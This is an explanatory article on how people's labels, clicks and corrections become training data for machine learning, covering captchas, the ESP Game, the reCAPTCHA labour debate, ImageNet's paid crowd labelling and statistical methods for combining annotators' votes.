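# Human labels, likes and corrections as training data for AI

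## What is human data labour, and where does it enter a machine learning system?

*Human data labour* is any human activity whose product goes into training or correcting a machine learning system, whether or not the person is paid or knows about it. A machine learning system learns a task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, and most of the examples come from people. Some of these people are contractors who spend the day sorting pictures or comparing two answers from a chatbot. Far more are ordinary users of websites and phones. When they solve a puzzle to prove that they are human, press a like button or let the keyboard fix a typo, a company can store what they did and train on it.

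### A photo app that learns to recognise dogs

Suppose a company wants its photo app to collect a user's dog pictures in one album. Rules for recognising dogs are hard to write, since cats also have ears, fur and four legs. So the company gathers 20,000 photographs and asks people to mark each one "dog" or "not dog". The collection is a *dataset*, each answer is a *label*, and a person who supplies such answers for training is an *annotator*.

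The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the photograph shows a dog. A formula then turns the gap between *p* and the label into a penalty. A common choice is −log *p* when the label is "dog" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "not dog". For a photograph labelled "dog", an output of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and an output of 0.9 gives about 0.1. *Training* means working out which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty, making those changes, and repeating the process with the next photographs many thousands of times.

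This procedure never checks whether a label matches the animal in the photograph. If annotators mark foxes as dogs, training adjusts the parameters so that the model is more likely to label foxes as dogs. The company normally holds back some labelled photographs to test the finished model, but annotators supplied those labels too, so a model that repeats their shared mistake scores higher than one that labels the foxes correctly.

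Microsoft's *Kaggle Cats and Dogs Dataset* (2024) describes a real dataset much like this one. The pet adoption site Petfinder.com gave Microsoft's researchers more than three million photographs of cats and dogs, which people at thousands of US animal shelters had sorted by hand, presumably while trying to find homes for the animals. Microsoft used the photographs for a captcha, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, in which visitors to a website had to tell the cats from the dogs. Lopez (2013) reported that by October 2013 the same pictures were being used in a contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, to write a program that could do the sorting.

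### The stages of a modern model

Most companies would now start with a model that has already gone through *pretraining*, rather than train one on the 20,000 photographs alone. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text or images collected in bulk, mostly from the web. The next stage is *fine-tuning*, which trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of data to shape how it behaves. For the photo app, this data is the labelled dogs. For a chatbot, it might be a few thousand questions with good answers written by people. Many developers then train the model on feedback. People judge the model's outputs, and further training makes the outputs they favoured more likely. Developers often do this with a reward model, a second model that predicts the human judgement.

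Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer on the data-labelling trade, describes the same sequence and puts the human labour in its later stages, after the raw data has done its part. For annotation that is right. But the raw data of pretraining is also something people made, and if making it counts, people enter at four points:

- They make the content. Someone took the photographs, wrote the captions and argued on the forums that a developer later copies in bulk.
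- They label it, or write model answers for fine-tuning.
- They judge outputs, by scoring an answer or choosing the better of two.
- They correct errors once the system is in use. A user who drags a wolf out of the dog album has produced a fresh label, and the company can add it to the next round of training.

Content and labelling are harder to separate than the list implies, because data workers also produce some of the "raw" data. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe tasks in which workers had to record themselves reading aloud, or upload selfies and pictures of rooms in their homes, because the developer needed examples that it did not have.

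### Three ways to sort the work

Data labour varies in whether people are paid for it and in what they know about it. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes knowing that a system captures one's activity from knowing what the data is for. For example, a Wikipedia editor knows that the site stores her edits, but may not know that a language model trained on them.

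*Explicit feedback* is a judgement that a person gives deliberately, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down. *Implicit feedback* is a judgement inferred from a user's behaviour, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a question or watching a video to the end. Implicit feedback is plentiful and takes no effort from the user, but the company has to guess what it means, because a video may play to the end whether the user liked it or fell asleep.

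Five everyday cases fall out roughly as follows.

| Activity | Pay | What the person usually knows | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a picture captcha | None, but the site stays shut without it | That it is a security check; seldom that the answer may become a label | Explicit |
| Drawing a dog in an online guessing game | None | That a program is reading the drawing; perhaps not that anyone keeps it | Neither, quite: the drawing is an example, and the word the player had to draw is its label |
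| Liking a post | None | That the platform records it; often that it affects what appears next | Explicit |
| Keeping an autocorrected word | None | Usually nothing | Implicit |
| Comparing two chatbot answers for a fee | Paid | That the choice is the product; often not whose product | Explicit |

The entries under knowledge are the least certain because they depend on the person. Li and colleagues point out that two people can complete the same captcha and produce the same label while only one of them understands what is going on. Awareness also goes out of date. Musicians and writers who put work online before generative models existed could not have known about a use that nobody had yet thought of. Neither could the staff at the animal shelters.

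Pay also doesn't clearly separate annotators from other people who supply data. Williams and Miceli describe Amazon delivery drivers who work for subcontractors in vans fitted with cameras that detect yawning and hard braking. The recordings help train the cameras' surveillance software. The drivers are paid to deliver parcels, not to supply this data, and neither their job descriptions nor the consent forms they sign call them AI trainers.

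### Is unpaid feedback work?

Fabio Morreale, who teaches music technology at the University of Auckland, and four colleagues argued in 2023 that people who train AI systems without realising it are "unwitting labourers", and that companies exploit them. Morreale's *AI is exploiting our unwitting, unwaged labour* makes the case for a general audience. AI systems that imitate people need records of people doing things that only people could do so far, such as reading a smudged word or sensing that two songs belong together. Companies get these records from things people do for other reasons. When many Spotify users put the same two songs in one playlist, this gives the recommendation software evidence that the songs have something in common. When someone moves a message to the spam folder, the spam filter gains a labelled example.

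In the group's account, the person does not know about the training, has not meaningfully agreed to it, gets no wage for it, and was trying to do something else, while the company gains something it can profit from. They consider this activity labour, and think that calling these people "users" or "customers" helps to conceal it. In their Marxist framework, exploitation means that a company keeps the surplus value others produce, so even informed consent would not cure it. A reader who thinks of exploitation as unfair dealing between two parties will need a further argument.

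The group argued from cases without surveying people about what they knew, and its claim that people don't know is probably too broad. Li and colleagues put recommendation systems towards the aware end of their scale, because people can see on the screen that their actions affect what appears next.

A harder objection is that people are not working when they produce data as a by-product of using a service. People in the technology business call such data "exhaust." A woman who keeps an autocorrected word wants it spelled properly, and she would have kept it even if the phone had made no record. The record takes her no extra effort to produce and is worth nothing to her. It becomes valuable only after a company has pooled it with millions of others and built something from them.

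A version of this objection has won in court. In 2014 a Massachusetts woman signing up for Gmail had to type two words from a reCAPTCHA, Google's captcha. According to her complaint, Google already knew the first word and used it as the test, while the second was a word that its scanning software had failed to read and served no security purpose. She sued, saying that Google was extracting free labour. The judge dismissed the case in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (Corley, 2016). She found nothing to suggest that a reasonable consumer would expect pay for a few seconds of typing, and wrote that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage." In a passage quoted in the blog post *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016), she also weighed any harm against the benefits, noting that the plaintiff got a free email account and that the transcriptions improved other free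 services such as Google Maps and Google Books.

Corley had to decide only whether the complaint stated a claim under consumer protection law, so the ruling does not settle whether typing the word was work. Part of the problem with the complaint was that the plaintiff never said which prompt she had seen or that she would have acted differently had she known. People do not expect pay for captchas because nobody has ever paid them for solving one, so the test of what a reasonable consumer expects is also somewhat circular, as Morreale's group complains.

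Defenders of the labour view also draw an analogy with housework. *Data Leverage* (2020), which treats data as labour rather than as "exhaust", cites feminist scholars of data science who argue that work hidden from public view is undervalued, and that studying how data is produced can make this work visible. Cooking dinner for one's own family is work even though the cook gets no wage and eats some of the dinner. Similarly, the lack of a wage and the benefit of a free Gmail account do not prove that a user has done no work.

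The other reply is that companies would otherwise have to pay for the same judgements. Williams and Miceli say that users' ratings and thumbs-up clicks save companies millions on checking by paid workers. If a contractor is paid to judge a chatbot's answer, it seems odd to say that a user who makes the same judgement has done no work. But this reply shows only that the judgement has value, and something can have value without being work, as when rain saves a farmer the cost of irrigation.

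Whether an act counts as labour seems to depend on whether the person did anything extra. On the facts alleged in the Google case, the second word clearly counts, because the plaintiff typed it only because Google wanted it read, not as a by-product of signing up for email. Housework is a fair comparison there, though typing a word takes only a few seconds. The autocorrected word and the playlist don't count, because those people acted only for themselves. A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is somewhere in between, since it takes deliberate effort but the user may hope to get a better product out of it.

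Even where the by-product objection holds, it only counts against paying wages. Williams and Miceli ask for a chance of fair pay, but also for clear information about how companies use people's data and for the ability to opt in or out. People can want that information and choice about their playlists without believing that making a playlist is a job. Li and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining data labour broadly, as any of the "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This definition covers both playlists and paid labelling, and leaves open what anyone is owed.

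### Hidden from whom?

Writers on the subject often call this labour invisible, in several senses. Users may not see it because the task looks like something else, as with the captcha. People who cannot tell that they are supplying data cannot decide to stop. Even people who know may continue, and Li and colleagues note that online workers sometimes complete tasks they find suspicious or invasive because they need the money.

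Paid annotators know that they are working but often do not know for whom. Many find their tasks through a *data vendor*, a company that recruits annotators and sells their work to AI developers. Privacy International cites a 2023 investigation by The Verge, which found that Kenyan workers on a platform called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale AI, a large vendor with clients such as OpenAI and Meta. Some did not know what their labels were for, and the projects had code names such as "Pillbox Bratwurst".

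Buyers may not know that people are doing the work either. Williams and Miceli report on security cameras sold as AI-powered when workers in Madagascar were watching the footage day and night. They also cite an investment firm's survey of 2,830 supposedly AI-focused start-ups in Europe, which found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of them. The survey is weaker evidence of hidden human labour than the cameras, because a firm without AI may just be selling ordinary software as AI.

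Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, has a standard form describing a version of the cat and dog pictures with 23,410 images. Under "Who are the annotators?", the form reads "More Information Needed". The answer is on Microsoft's download page but was not copied to the form.

Large developers disclose little more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. Twelve of the questions cover how a company acquires its data, including whether it trains on its users' activity, how it tells them so, and how much it pays data workers, where they live and what protections they have. The average score on those twelve was 31%. IBM scored 100%, OpenAI 8%, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI 0%. The twelve questions also cover web crawling and synthetic data, so the average does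 not measure openness about labour alone, but a company that scores zero has disclosed nothing about labour either. IBM's result suggests that a company can answer such questions if it wants to.

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports a decline in transparency. Some of the drop in scores may be due to harder questions, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of them and made others stricter.

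SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies, says AI developers rarely disclose whether they use their own staff for data work or go through intermediaries, so researchers have mostly had to ask the workers. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) used a questionnaire and treated the workers as co-producers of the research. It pieced together from their answers labour relations that the industry had kept secret.

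## How do captchas and games turn answers into labels?

A website that collects labels from strangers has no answer key, so if a visitor types "purse" under a picture, the site has no way to check whether the picture shows a purse or the visitor just wanted to get to the next page. In the 2000s Luis von Ahn, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on a game and a captcha that both check answers by comparing responses from people who cannot talk to each other.

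### Two strangers and a purse

Games were used to collect labels before captchas were. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a game in which a server pairs two players at random and shows both the same picture. Neither can see what the other types, and they score when both have typed the same word. In one example, the first player types "purse", "bag" and "brown". The second types "handbag" and then "purse", and "purse" becomes a label for the picture. A round lasts two and a half minutes and covers up to 15 pictures.

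The only instruction to players in the ESP Game is to think like each other, which is why von Ahn and Dabbish gave it that name. Nobody is asked to describe the picture, but it is all that two strangers have in common, so a word for something in it is their best guess.

Without another rule, the game would mostly collect safe words such as "man". Once a pair has agreed on a word, the game bans it for that picture, so the next pair has to find another. The game shows up to six of these taboo words and retires a picture when pairs keep passing on it. Players could also try to cheat by using a website to agree that they will all type "a" every time. Random pairing makes this harder, and a sudden drop in the time that pairs take to agree would reveal the cheating. The server could then match the cheaters with recordings of earlier players who had typed real words.

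In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures, and 33 of them played for more than 50 hours each. A pair of players produced an average of 3.89 labels a minute. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that, at that rate, 5,000 people playing round the clock could put one word on every picture in Google's index in 31 days.

The labels were mostly good. Fifteen people who had not played looked at 20 pictures with six labels each, and said they would use an average of 5.1 of the six to describe each picture to someone who couldn't see it. Another 15 wrote their own descriptions, and the three most common words for each picture were always among the game's labels. However, the 20 pictures came from just 1,023 that already had more than five labels, so the test left out pictures on which players had struggled to agree.

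A match shows what two strangers expect each other to type, which depends on who is playing. In Von Ahn and Dabbish's example, most players shown photographs of a university's staff would type "man" or "woman", but students at that university might type the names. Von Ahn and Dabbish also expected labels to go out of date. In 2004, players might type "criminal" for a picture of Michael Jackson that would have been labelled "superstar" twenty years earlier.

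Google licensed the ESP game in 2006 and ran its own version, Image Labeler, to improve its image search. Image Labeler closed in September 2011, according to EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013). A later Google game, Quick, Draw!, reversed the task by giving players a word and collecting their drawings of it.

### One word through reCAPTCHA

People play a game only if it is fun, but they will solve a captcha to get an email account. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues estimated in *reCAPTCHA* (2008) that people were typing more than 100 million captchas a day, and set out to use that time to digitise old books and newspapers. Text-reading software failed on about a fifth of the words in older, faded print.

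Two text-reading programs, for example, each try to read the word "morning" on a scanned page. If they disagree, or if the result isn't in an English dictionary, the system marks the word as suspicious. It cuts out the image of the word, distorts it further and shows it to a website visitor next to a *control word*, "overlooks", for which it already has the answer. The two words appear in random order and the visitor has to type both, but the system checks only "overlooks". If she types that correctly, the system assumes she is human, lets her in and records whatever she typed for the other word as a vote.

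A person's answer counts as one vote and a program's reading as half a vote, and a reading needs at least 2.5 votes to win. If the first program runs the *r* and the *n* in "morning" together and reads "moming", that reading starts with half a vote. Whether it wins depends on the second program's reading and the visitors' answers.

| Second program reads | Visitors type | Votes for "morning" | Result |
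|---|---|---|---|
| "morning" | "morning", "morning" | 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 | Settled after two people |
| "rnorning" | "morning", "morning", "morning" | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Settled after three people; "morning" becomes a control word for later visitors |
| "rnorning" | "morning", "mourning", "morning" | 1 + 1 = 2 | Not settled; the word goes to a fourth person |

If six people ask for a different word before any reading is accepted, the system discards the word as unreadable. About 68% of words needed answers from only two people. For two answers to be enough, both must have agreed with at least one of the programs, so for most words, visitors were confirming a reading that software had already produced.

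The rule can also accept a wrong answer. If one program reads "modern" as "modem" and the first two visitors do the same, "modem" gets the 2.5 votes it needs. A final clean-up step fixes some predictable errors of this sort. The rule also gives equal weight to everyone who types the control word correctly, however careless they are, whereas later methods estimate how reliable each annotator is.

To test the system, the team took 50 *New York Times* articles from five years between 1860 and 1970 and had two professionals transcribe them. Of the 24,080 words, reCAPTCHA got 216 wrong, an accuracy of 99.1%. One of the text-reading programs, working alone, got 3,976 wrong, an accuracy of 83.5%. The professionals' transcription had 189 errors before the team corrected it, so people typing single words without context did almost as well as two professionals who could see the whole page. Many of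 reCAPTCHA's errors came from the software, which sometimes missed a word entirely, so no visitor saw it.

In the first year, people solved more than 1.2 billion of these captchas and deciphered over 440 million words, or about 2.7 captchas per word. The team estimated that this was equivalent to 17,600 books. By then the service was processing about 160 books a day, and more than 1,500 full-time workers would have been needed to type those out in full by the usual professional method.

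reCAPTCHA took people about as long as the captchas it replaced, even with the second word, the one at issue in the Gmail lawsuit. In the team's test, 1,000 people averaged 13.1 seconds on reCAPTCHA's two words, and another 1,000 averaged 13.5 seconds on an ordinary captcha of seven random letters. A captcha with only the control word would presumably have been quicker than either.

Many users didn't seem to mind. Websites that switched to reCAPTCHA typically got fewer complaints, partly, the team thought, because people liked the idea of helping to digitise books. Von Ahn seems to have known that this goodwill depended on the cause. In 2009, the year Google bought reCAPTCHA, he said in an interview that the system could also digitise cheques, but "banks already make enough money" (quoted in Riley and Mason-Wilkes, *Dark citizen science*, 2023).

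### From words to traffic lights

In March 2012 Google began to replace one of the two words in some captchas with a photograph of a house number from Street View, its collection of street-level pictures. *Google reCAPTCHAs now featuring Street View addresses* (Stevens, 2012) reported that Google called this an experiment and said it used such numbers to make Street View more accurate. Google's *Street View and reCAPTCHA technology* (2014) later announced software that could find and read the numbers by itself and match them to addresses on the map.

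This research also undermined the captcha. In *Are you a robot?*, Shet (2014), then Google's product manager for reCAPTCHA, wrote that software could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. His post introduced what became known as reCAPTCHA v2. Most visitors only have to tick a box marked "I'm not a robot", while software judges from their behaviour whether they are likely to be human. Visitors who look suspicious have to tap all the pictures in a grid that match a clue. Shet's examples were cats and turkeys, but street signs, bicycles and traffic lights became the familiar ones. In 2018 Google added v3, which runs in the background and gives the website a score for each visitor.

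A picture grid can collect labels the same way the two-word captcha did. If six of nine pictures are already labeled, the system can test the visitor on those six and collect new labels for the other three. If all nine are already labeled, the grid only tests the visitor. Microsoft's captcha with cats and dogs worked this way, because shelter staff had already sorted the animals.

A competitor, hCaptcha, sells labels openly. Its *Cost-effective data labeling at scale* offers AI developers millions of tasks a day. The customer supplies the data, chooses a type of label, such as a category or a box drawn around an object, and pays for the accuracy it needs. hCaptcha suggests 99.99% confidence for safety-critical uses and a more moderate level for a mobile game feature. If the customer has no correct answers to check against, hCaptcha offers to build a set as the tasks run, much as reCAPTCHA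 turned settled words into control words. It can also send jobs to other workforces, so some of its labels may come from people who aren't trying to log in.

### Do the traffic lights train driverless cars?

Many people believe they are training Google's driverless cars when they click on traffic lights. *Google is Using You* (drewchapin, 2018), a HackerNoon article, quotes hCaptcha's founder, Eli-Shaoul Khedouri, as saying that people who "click on the car" help train Google's self-driving car project. Khedouri runs a rival service, so he isn't neutral. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* makes a similar claim about street signs.

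According to Riley and Mason-Wilkes, people inferred from the pictures that the answers trained car software. The guess is reasonable but weak, because Street View cameras photograph the same streets that drivers see, and a company that makes maps has its own reasons to look for shop fronts and street signs. A tap on a grid is also a crude label. It shows that part of a traffic light is somewhere in the square, whereas hCaptcha's customers can order exact outlines. When Vox published the claim in 2021, Google denied it and Vox issued a retraction. A Google spokesperson said at the time that the data was used only to improve Google Maps. Some car software may still have learned from the answers, but there is little evidence for this beyond the subject of the photographs.

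There is much better evidence that captcha answers trained machine learning systems of some kind, because Google used to advertise it. On a page promoting the service, *Easy on humans*, Google told website owners that each solved captcha helps to "annotate images, and build machine learning datasets". One of the page's slogans was "Stop a bot. Build a bot." A user of the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange (2016) quoted the same wording, and an archived copy of the page from May 2024 still has it.

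Google gave a different account two months later. Vumetric's *Forget security* (2024) records that on 24 July 2024 the technology news site The Register covered a paper by researchers in California who accused Google of extracting unpaid labour through reCAPTCHA. A Google spokesperson told The Register in a statement, reproduced in a forum thread titled *Article: Forget security*, that the v2 pictures "are all pre-labeled and user input plays no role in image labeling". By this account, every picture now works like a control word in the 2008 design, whose answer was already known.

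Perhaps the page and the spokesperson's statement were true at different times. Google may have needed human labels in 2014, stopped needing them once its software could label street scenes, and never updated the page. That seems the most likely explanation, and the spokesperson spoke only in the present tense. But the page and the statement contradict each other for the middle of 2024. Google's statements from 2021 are also hard to reconcile. In a blog post that year, quoted in Pixel Envy's *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith*, Google described reCAPTCHA Enterprise as "a pure security product" and said that it used the information for no other purpose. That rules out using it for Google Maps, unless the spokesperson meant another version of reCAPTCHA.

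Outsiders can't check, because Google doesn't disclose exactly how reCAPTCHA works. Riley and Mason-Wilkes compare it with Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort photographs of galaxies by shape. The clicking is much the same, and astronomers have used the volunteers' answers to train software that now does the sorting. But Galaxy Zoo's volunteers know what their answers are for and can stop whenever they like. Riley and Mason-Wilkes think reCAPTCHA could become a project of the same kind if a text box explained the purpose and let people take the test without contributing data.

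### Where the 819 million hours come from

*Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* (2025), the paper that The Register covered, is also the source of the widely repeated estimate that people have spent 819 million unpaid hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion in wages. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik put the v2 captcha on a real web page at the University of California, Irvine, where students create accounts and recover passwords. Over 13 months they timed more than 3,600 people, who did not know they were in a study. Ticking the box took 1.85 seconds on average, and a picture challenge took 10.4 seconds. The average across all sessions was 3.53 seconds.

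This part of the paper is solid, but only one number from it goes into the estimate.

| | Typed words (v1) | Tick box and pictures (v2) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Assumed sessions per day | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Total sessions | 183 billion | 329 billion | 512 billion |
| Seconds per session | 9.8 | 3.53 | about 5.8 |
| Hours | 497 million | 322 million | 819 million |
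| Wages at $7.50 an hour | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.1 billion |

About 60% of the hours come from typed words (v1), which the Irvine study did not measure. The 9.8-second figure is a historical average for distorted text. Using von Ahn's 13.1 seconds instead would raise the v1 total to about 660 million hours. Press reports often wrongly attribute all 819 million hours to v2, as does the paper's introduction.

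The number of sessions is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a 2010 Google FAQ, and Searles and colleagues assume that the daily figure stayed the same for 14 years. Their introduction gives it as 100 million distinct daily users, but their calculation uses 100 million captchas solved per day, which is the same only if each user solves exactly one a day. They regard the figure as a generous lower bound, and they may be right, since reCAPTCHA grew from about 40,000 websites in 2008 to over 13 million in 2023. But Google says that most of its customers have moved to v3, which usually takes none of the visitor's time.

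The solving times are uncertain too. Students at a computing school are probably quicker than most people, and paid online workers in an earlier study took roughly twice as long. The federal minimum wage was $7.25, not $7.50, which lowers the total to $5.9 billion. The second digit of each of these numbers is unreliable, and Searles and colleagues warn that a trained economist would find their analysis amateurish.

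Even if the total is about right, much of the time produced no labels. The paper assumes that only 20% of v2 sessions involved pictures. In the other 263 billion, visitors only ticked a box, which told Google something about them but labelled no image. People spent about half their typing time on control words, which leaves some 250 million hours for words that Google needed. The picture challenges took about 190 million hours, which count as labelling only if Google used the answers. On the paper's assumptions, people therefore spent roughly 250 to 440 million hours on unpaid labelling, about a third to a half of the headline figure.

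Searles and colleagues also value the labels themselves, at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion. They assume that each of 250 billion sessions yielded one label, worth $35 to $129 per thousand. But reCAPTCHA needed about 2.7 sessions to settle a word, and probably no one would pay that much for single words from an 1860 newspaper. Their largest figure is $888 billion for tracking cookies, for which they count a new cookie, at its full lifetime value, in every v2 session. Pixel Envy points out that this would be nearly half of all Google's revenue since it bought reCAPTCHA.

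### What Google may do with the answers now

Software can now solve captchas, as United Nations University's *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* explains. Software that can solve a picture puzzle can usually label the picture too, so the puzzles have also lost most of their value as a source of labels. They are becoming rarer, and Google is trying out replacements. Pixel Envy's *The CAPTCHA Is Changing and, for Many, Increasingly Invisible* quotes a Google employee who told WIRED about asking visitors to scan a QR code or make a hand gesture, neither of which labels a photograph.

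Google's legal role in reCAPTCHA has also changed. In data protection law, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles it on the controller's behalf. Google used to describe itself as an independent controller of the data it handled in running reCAPTCHA. On 2 April 2026 it became a processor, and the websites that use reCAPTCHA became the sole controllers. In Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google commits to processing the data only as needed to provide and maintain the service and to keep its defences effective against new threats.

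Under that wording, Google can no longer use people's answers to improve Maps or to build image datasets for researchers. It can still use them to get better at telling people from bots, which could well involve training a model on them. Google says its terms already contained this limit, and the FAQ does not cover answers people gave before the change. The reCAPTCHA badge no longer links to Google's privacy policy and terms of use, and Google now encourages each website to make sure its own privacy notice covers what reCAPTCHA does.

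## How do paid crowds label images, and how good are the labels?

Players of the ESP Game could type any word they liked, and two strangers in a hurry tend to agree on "bird" rather than "sparrow". They also typed words with two meanings, such as "bank". A group at Princeton University avoided both problems when it built ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs published in 2009. The group started with a list of things, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid people to pick out the pictures that really showed it. ImageNet became the standard test of whether software can recognise objects, so researchers have repeatedly checked its labels.

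### From a dictionary to 14 million pictures

The list of categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into about 80,000 sets of synonyms. Each set has one meaning, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate entries. For *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) sent each entry's synonyms to several search engines, in English and in languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced more than 10,000 candidate pictures per entry on average, but only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

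The ImageNet team paid people to label its images because it reasoned that labels made by software could only be as good as the best software of the time, according to slides from ImageNet (2017). It used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post small tasks and pay strangers to do them. Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. Williams and Miceli put the pay on platforms of this kind at under $2 an hour.

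Each worker saw the name of a category, such as "Burmese cat", with a definition, a Wikipedia link and a set of candidate pictures, and selected the pictures that contained it. Workers disagreed more about Burmese cats than about cats, so Deng's team let the number of votes vary. For each category, at least ten workers voted on a first batch of pictures. The team used those votes to work out how likely a picture was to contain the object, given any combination of answers.

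| Votes so far | Chance that it shows a cat | Chance that it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Workers voted on each remaining picture until it passed a set confidence threshold. If the threshold were 0.95, two yes votes would be enough to label a picture as a cat, but even three would not be enough to label it as a Burmese cat.

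By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Most research uses a smaller set made for a yearly contest, with 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. Independent checkers found that 99.7% of the labels were correct in a sample of animal and vehicle categories, and the contest's organisers found five errors in 1,500 test pictures.

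### One good annotator against two careless ones

ImageNet's voting table allows for hard categories but gives every worker's vote the same weight. Suppose the photo app from the first section hires three annotators to mark pictures "dog" or "not dog". Ana and Ben rush and are each right 60% of the time, while Chloe is right 95% of the time. If Ana and Ben mark a picture of a fox "dog" and Chloe marks it "not dog", a majority vote will wrongly label it "dog".

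We can now take their accuracy into account, assuming that dogs and other animals are equally common. If the picture shows a dog, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.018. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.152. The probability of "not dog" is therefore 0.152 ÷ (0.018 + 0.152), or about 0.89, so we accept Chloe's answer over the other two.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a similar case and also get a probability of 0.89 that the lone dissenter is right. Their annotators are closer in skill, but they assume that 80% of items belong to the category she chose, which raises the probability. If the categories were equally common, it would drop to 0.66.

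All this requires knowing how accurate each person is, and a company with no answer key doesn't know. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved the problem for patient records, where several doctors may note different answers and nobody can look up the true one. Their method estimates the labels and the error rates together:

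1. Guess the labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guesses to estimate that person's error rates, and count how common each label is.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of every label, as in the fox example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The pattern of agreement can reveal how accurate each person is without anyone checking the photographs. Ana and Ben agree with each other on 52% of pictures, while each agrees with Chloe on 59%. For a person with accuracy *a*, let *m* = 2*a* − 1, so that *m* is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If people make their mistakes independently, and are equally accurate on dogs and on other animals, then two people who agree at a rate *r* satisfy 2*r* − 1 = *m*₁ × *m*₂. That product is 0.04 for Ana and Ben, and 0.18 for Chloe with either of them. Multiplying Chloe's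 two products and dividing by Ana and Ben's gives her own *m* squared, which is 0.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.04 = 0.81. So her *m* is 0.9, which gives 95%, her true accuracy.

An *m* of −0.9 would fit just as well, so the method works only if most people are trying to answer correctly. Passonneau and Carpenter note that it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones if too many annotators give wrong answers on purpose. One such annotator is harmless, since someone who is always wrong is as informative as someone who is always right. The full method also keeps separate error rates for each label, so a person who answers "dog" to 90% of pictures, whatever they show, has no influence.

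### When the minority isn't wrong

The method assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, annotators' answers are independent. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption. The assumption fails when a group of annotators share an interpretation. Suppose annotators are asked whether a photograph of a straw mat that a family sleeps on shows a bed. One annotator in five grew up sleeping on a mat and says yes. The method will probably choose "no", count each yes as an error, and give these annotators' yes answers less weight on ordinary beds too. It can also give an expert's answers less weight if most of the other annotators mistake foxes for dogs.

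In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, with five answers per item. As the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed rose, five methods, including Dawid and Skene's and majority vote, kept finding the majority's answer but missed the minority's more and more often. This was inevitable because these methods give each item only one label.

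The effect on how competent annotators appear is less obvious. In simulations, competence estimates from MACE, a later relative of Dawid and Skene's method, correlated at only 0.58 with the annotators' true competence, against 0.81 for the new method, which estimates a separate label for each group of annotators. A company could easily mistake good annotators who disagree for bad ones. The simulated annotators behave exactly as the new method assumes, though, so the comparison favors that method.

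How often annotators have good reason to disagree depends on the task. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined disputed labels in a set of posts marked for sexism and judged 76% of the disagreements valid, mostly because more than one answer was defensible. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another and kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of the field, adds that a project can raise its score on the usual measures of annotator agreement by dropping the people who dissent. Dawid and Skene's assumption that each item has one correct label fits photographs of foxes much better than it fits insults.

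### How many of ImageNet's labels are wrong?

Later audits found a far higher error rate than five in 1,500 pictures. Much of the difference probably arose because workers only had to confirm a proposed label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that the task gave them no alternative. Someone who sees a long feathery object and the word "quill" may well click yes, but would recognize a boa if "feather boa" were also an option.

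For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected the labels that six image-recognition models proposed for ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. For each of the 24,889 pictures on which the models did not all back the original label, five people judged up to eight labels at once. The team combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method because majority voting did worse. It found no acceptable label for 3,163 pictures, and it found pairs of categories that nobody could tell apart, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

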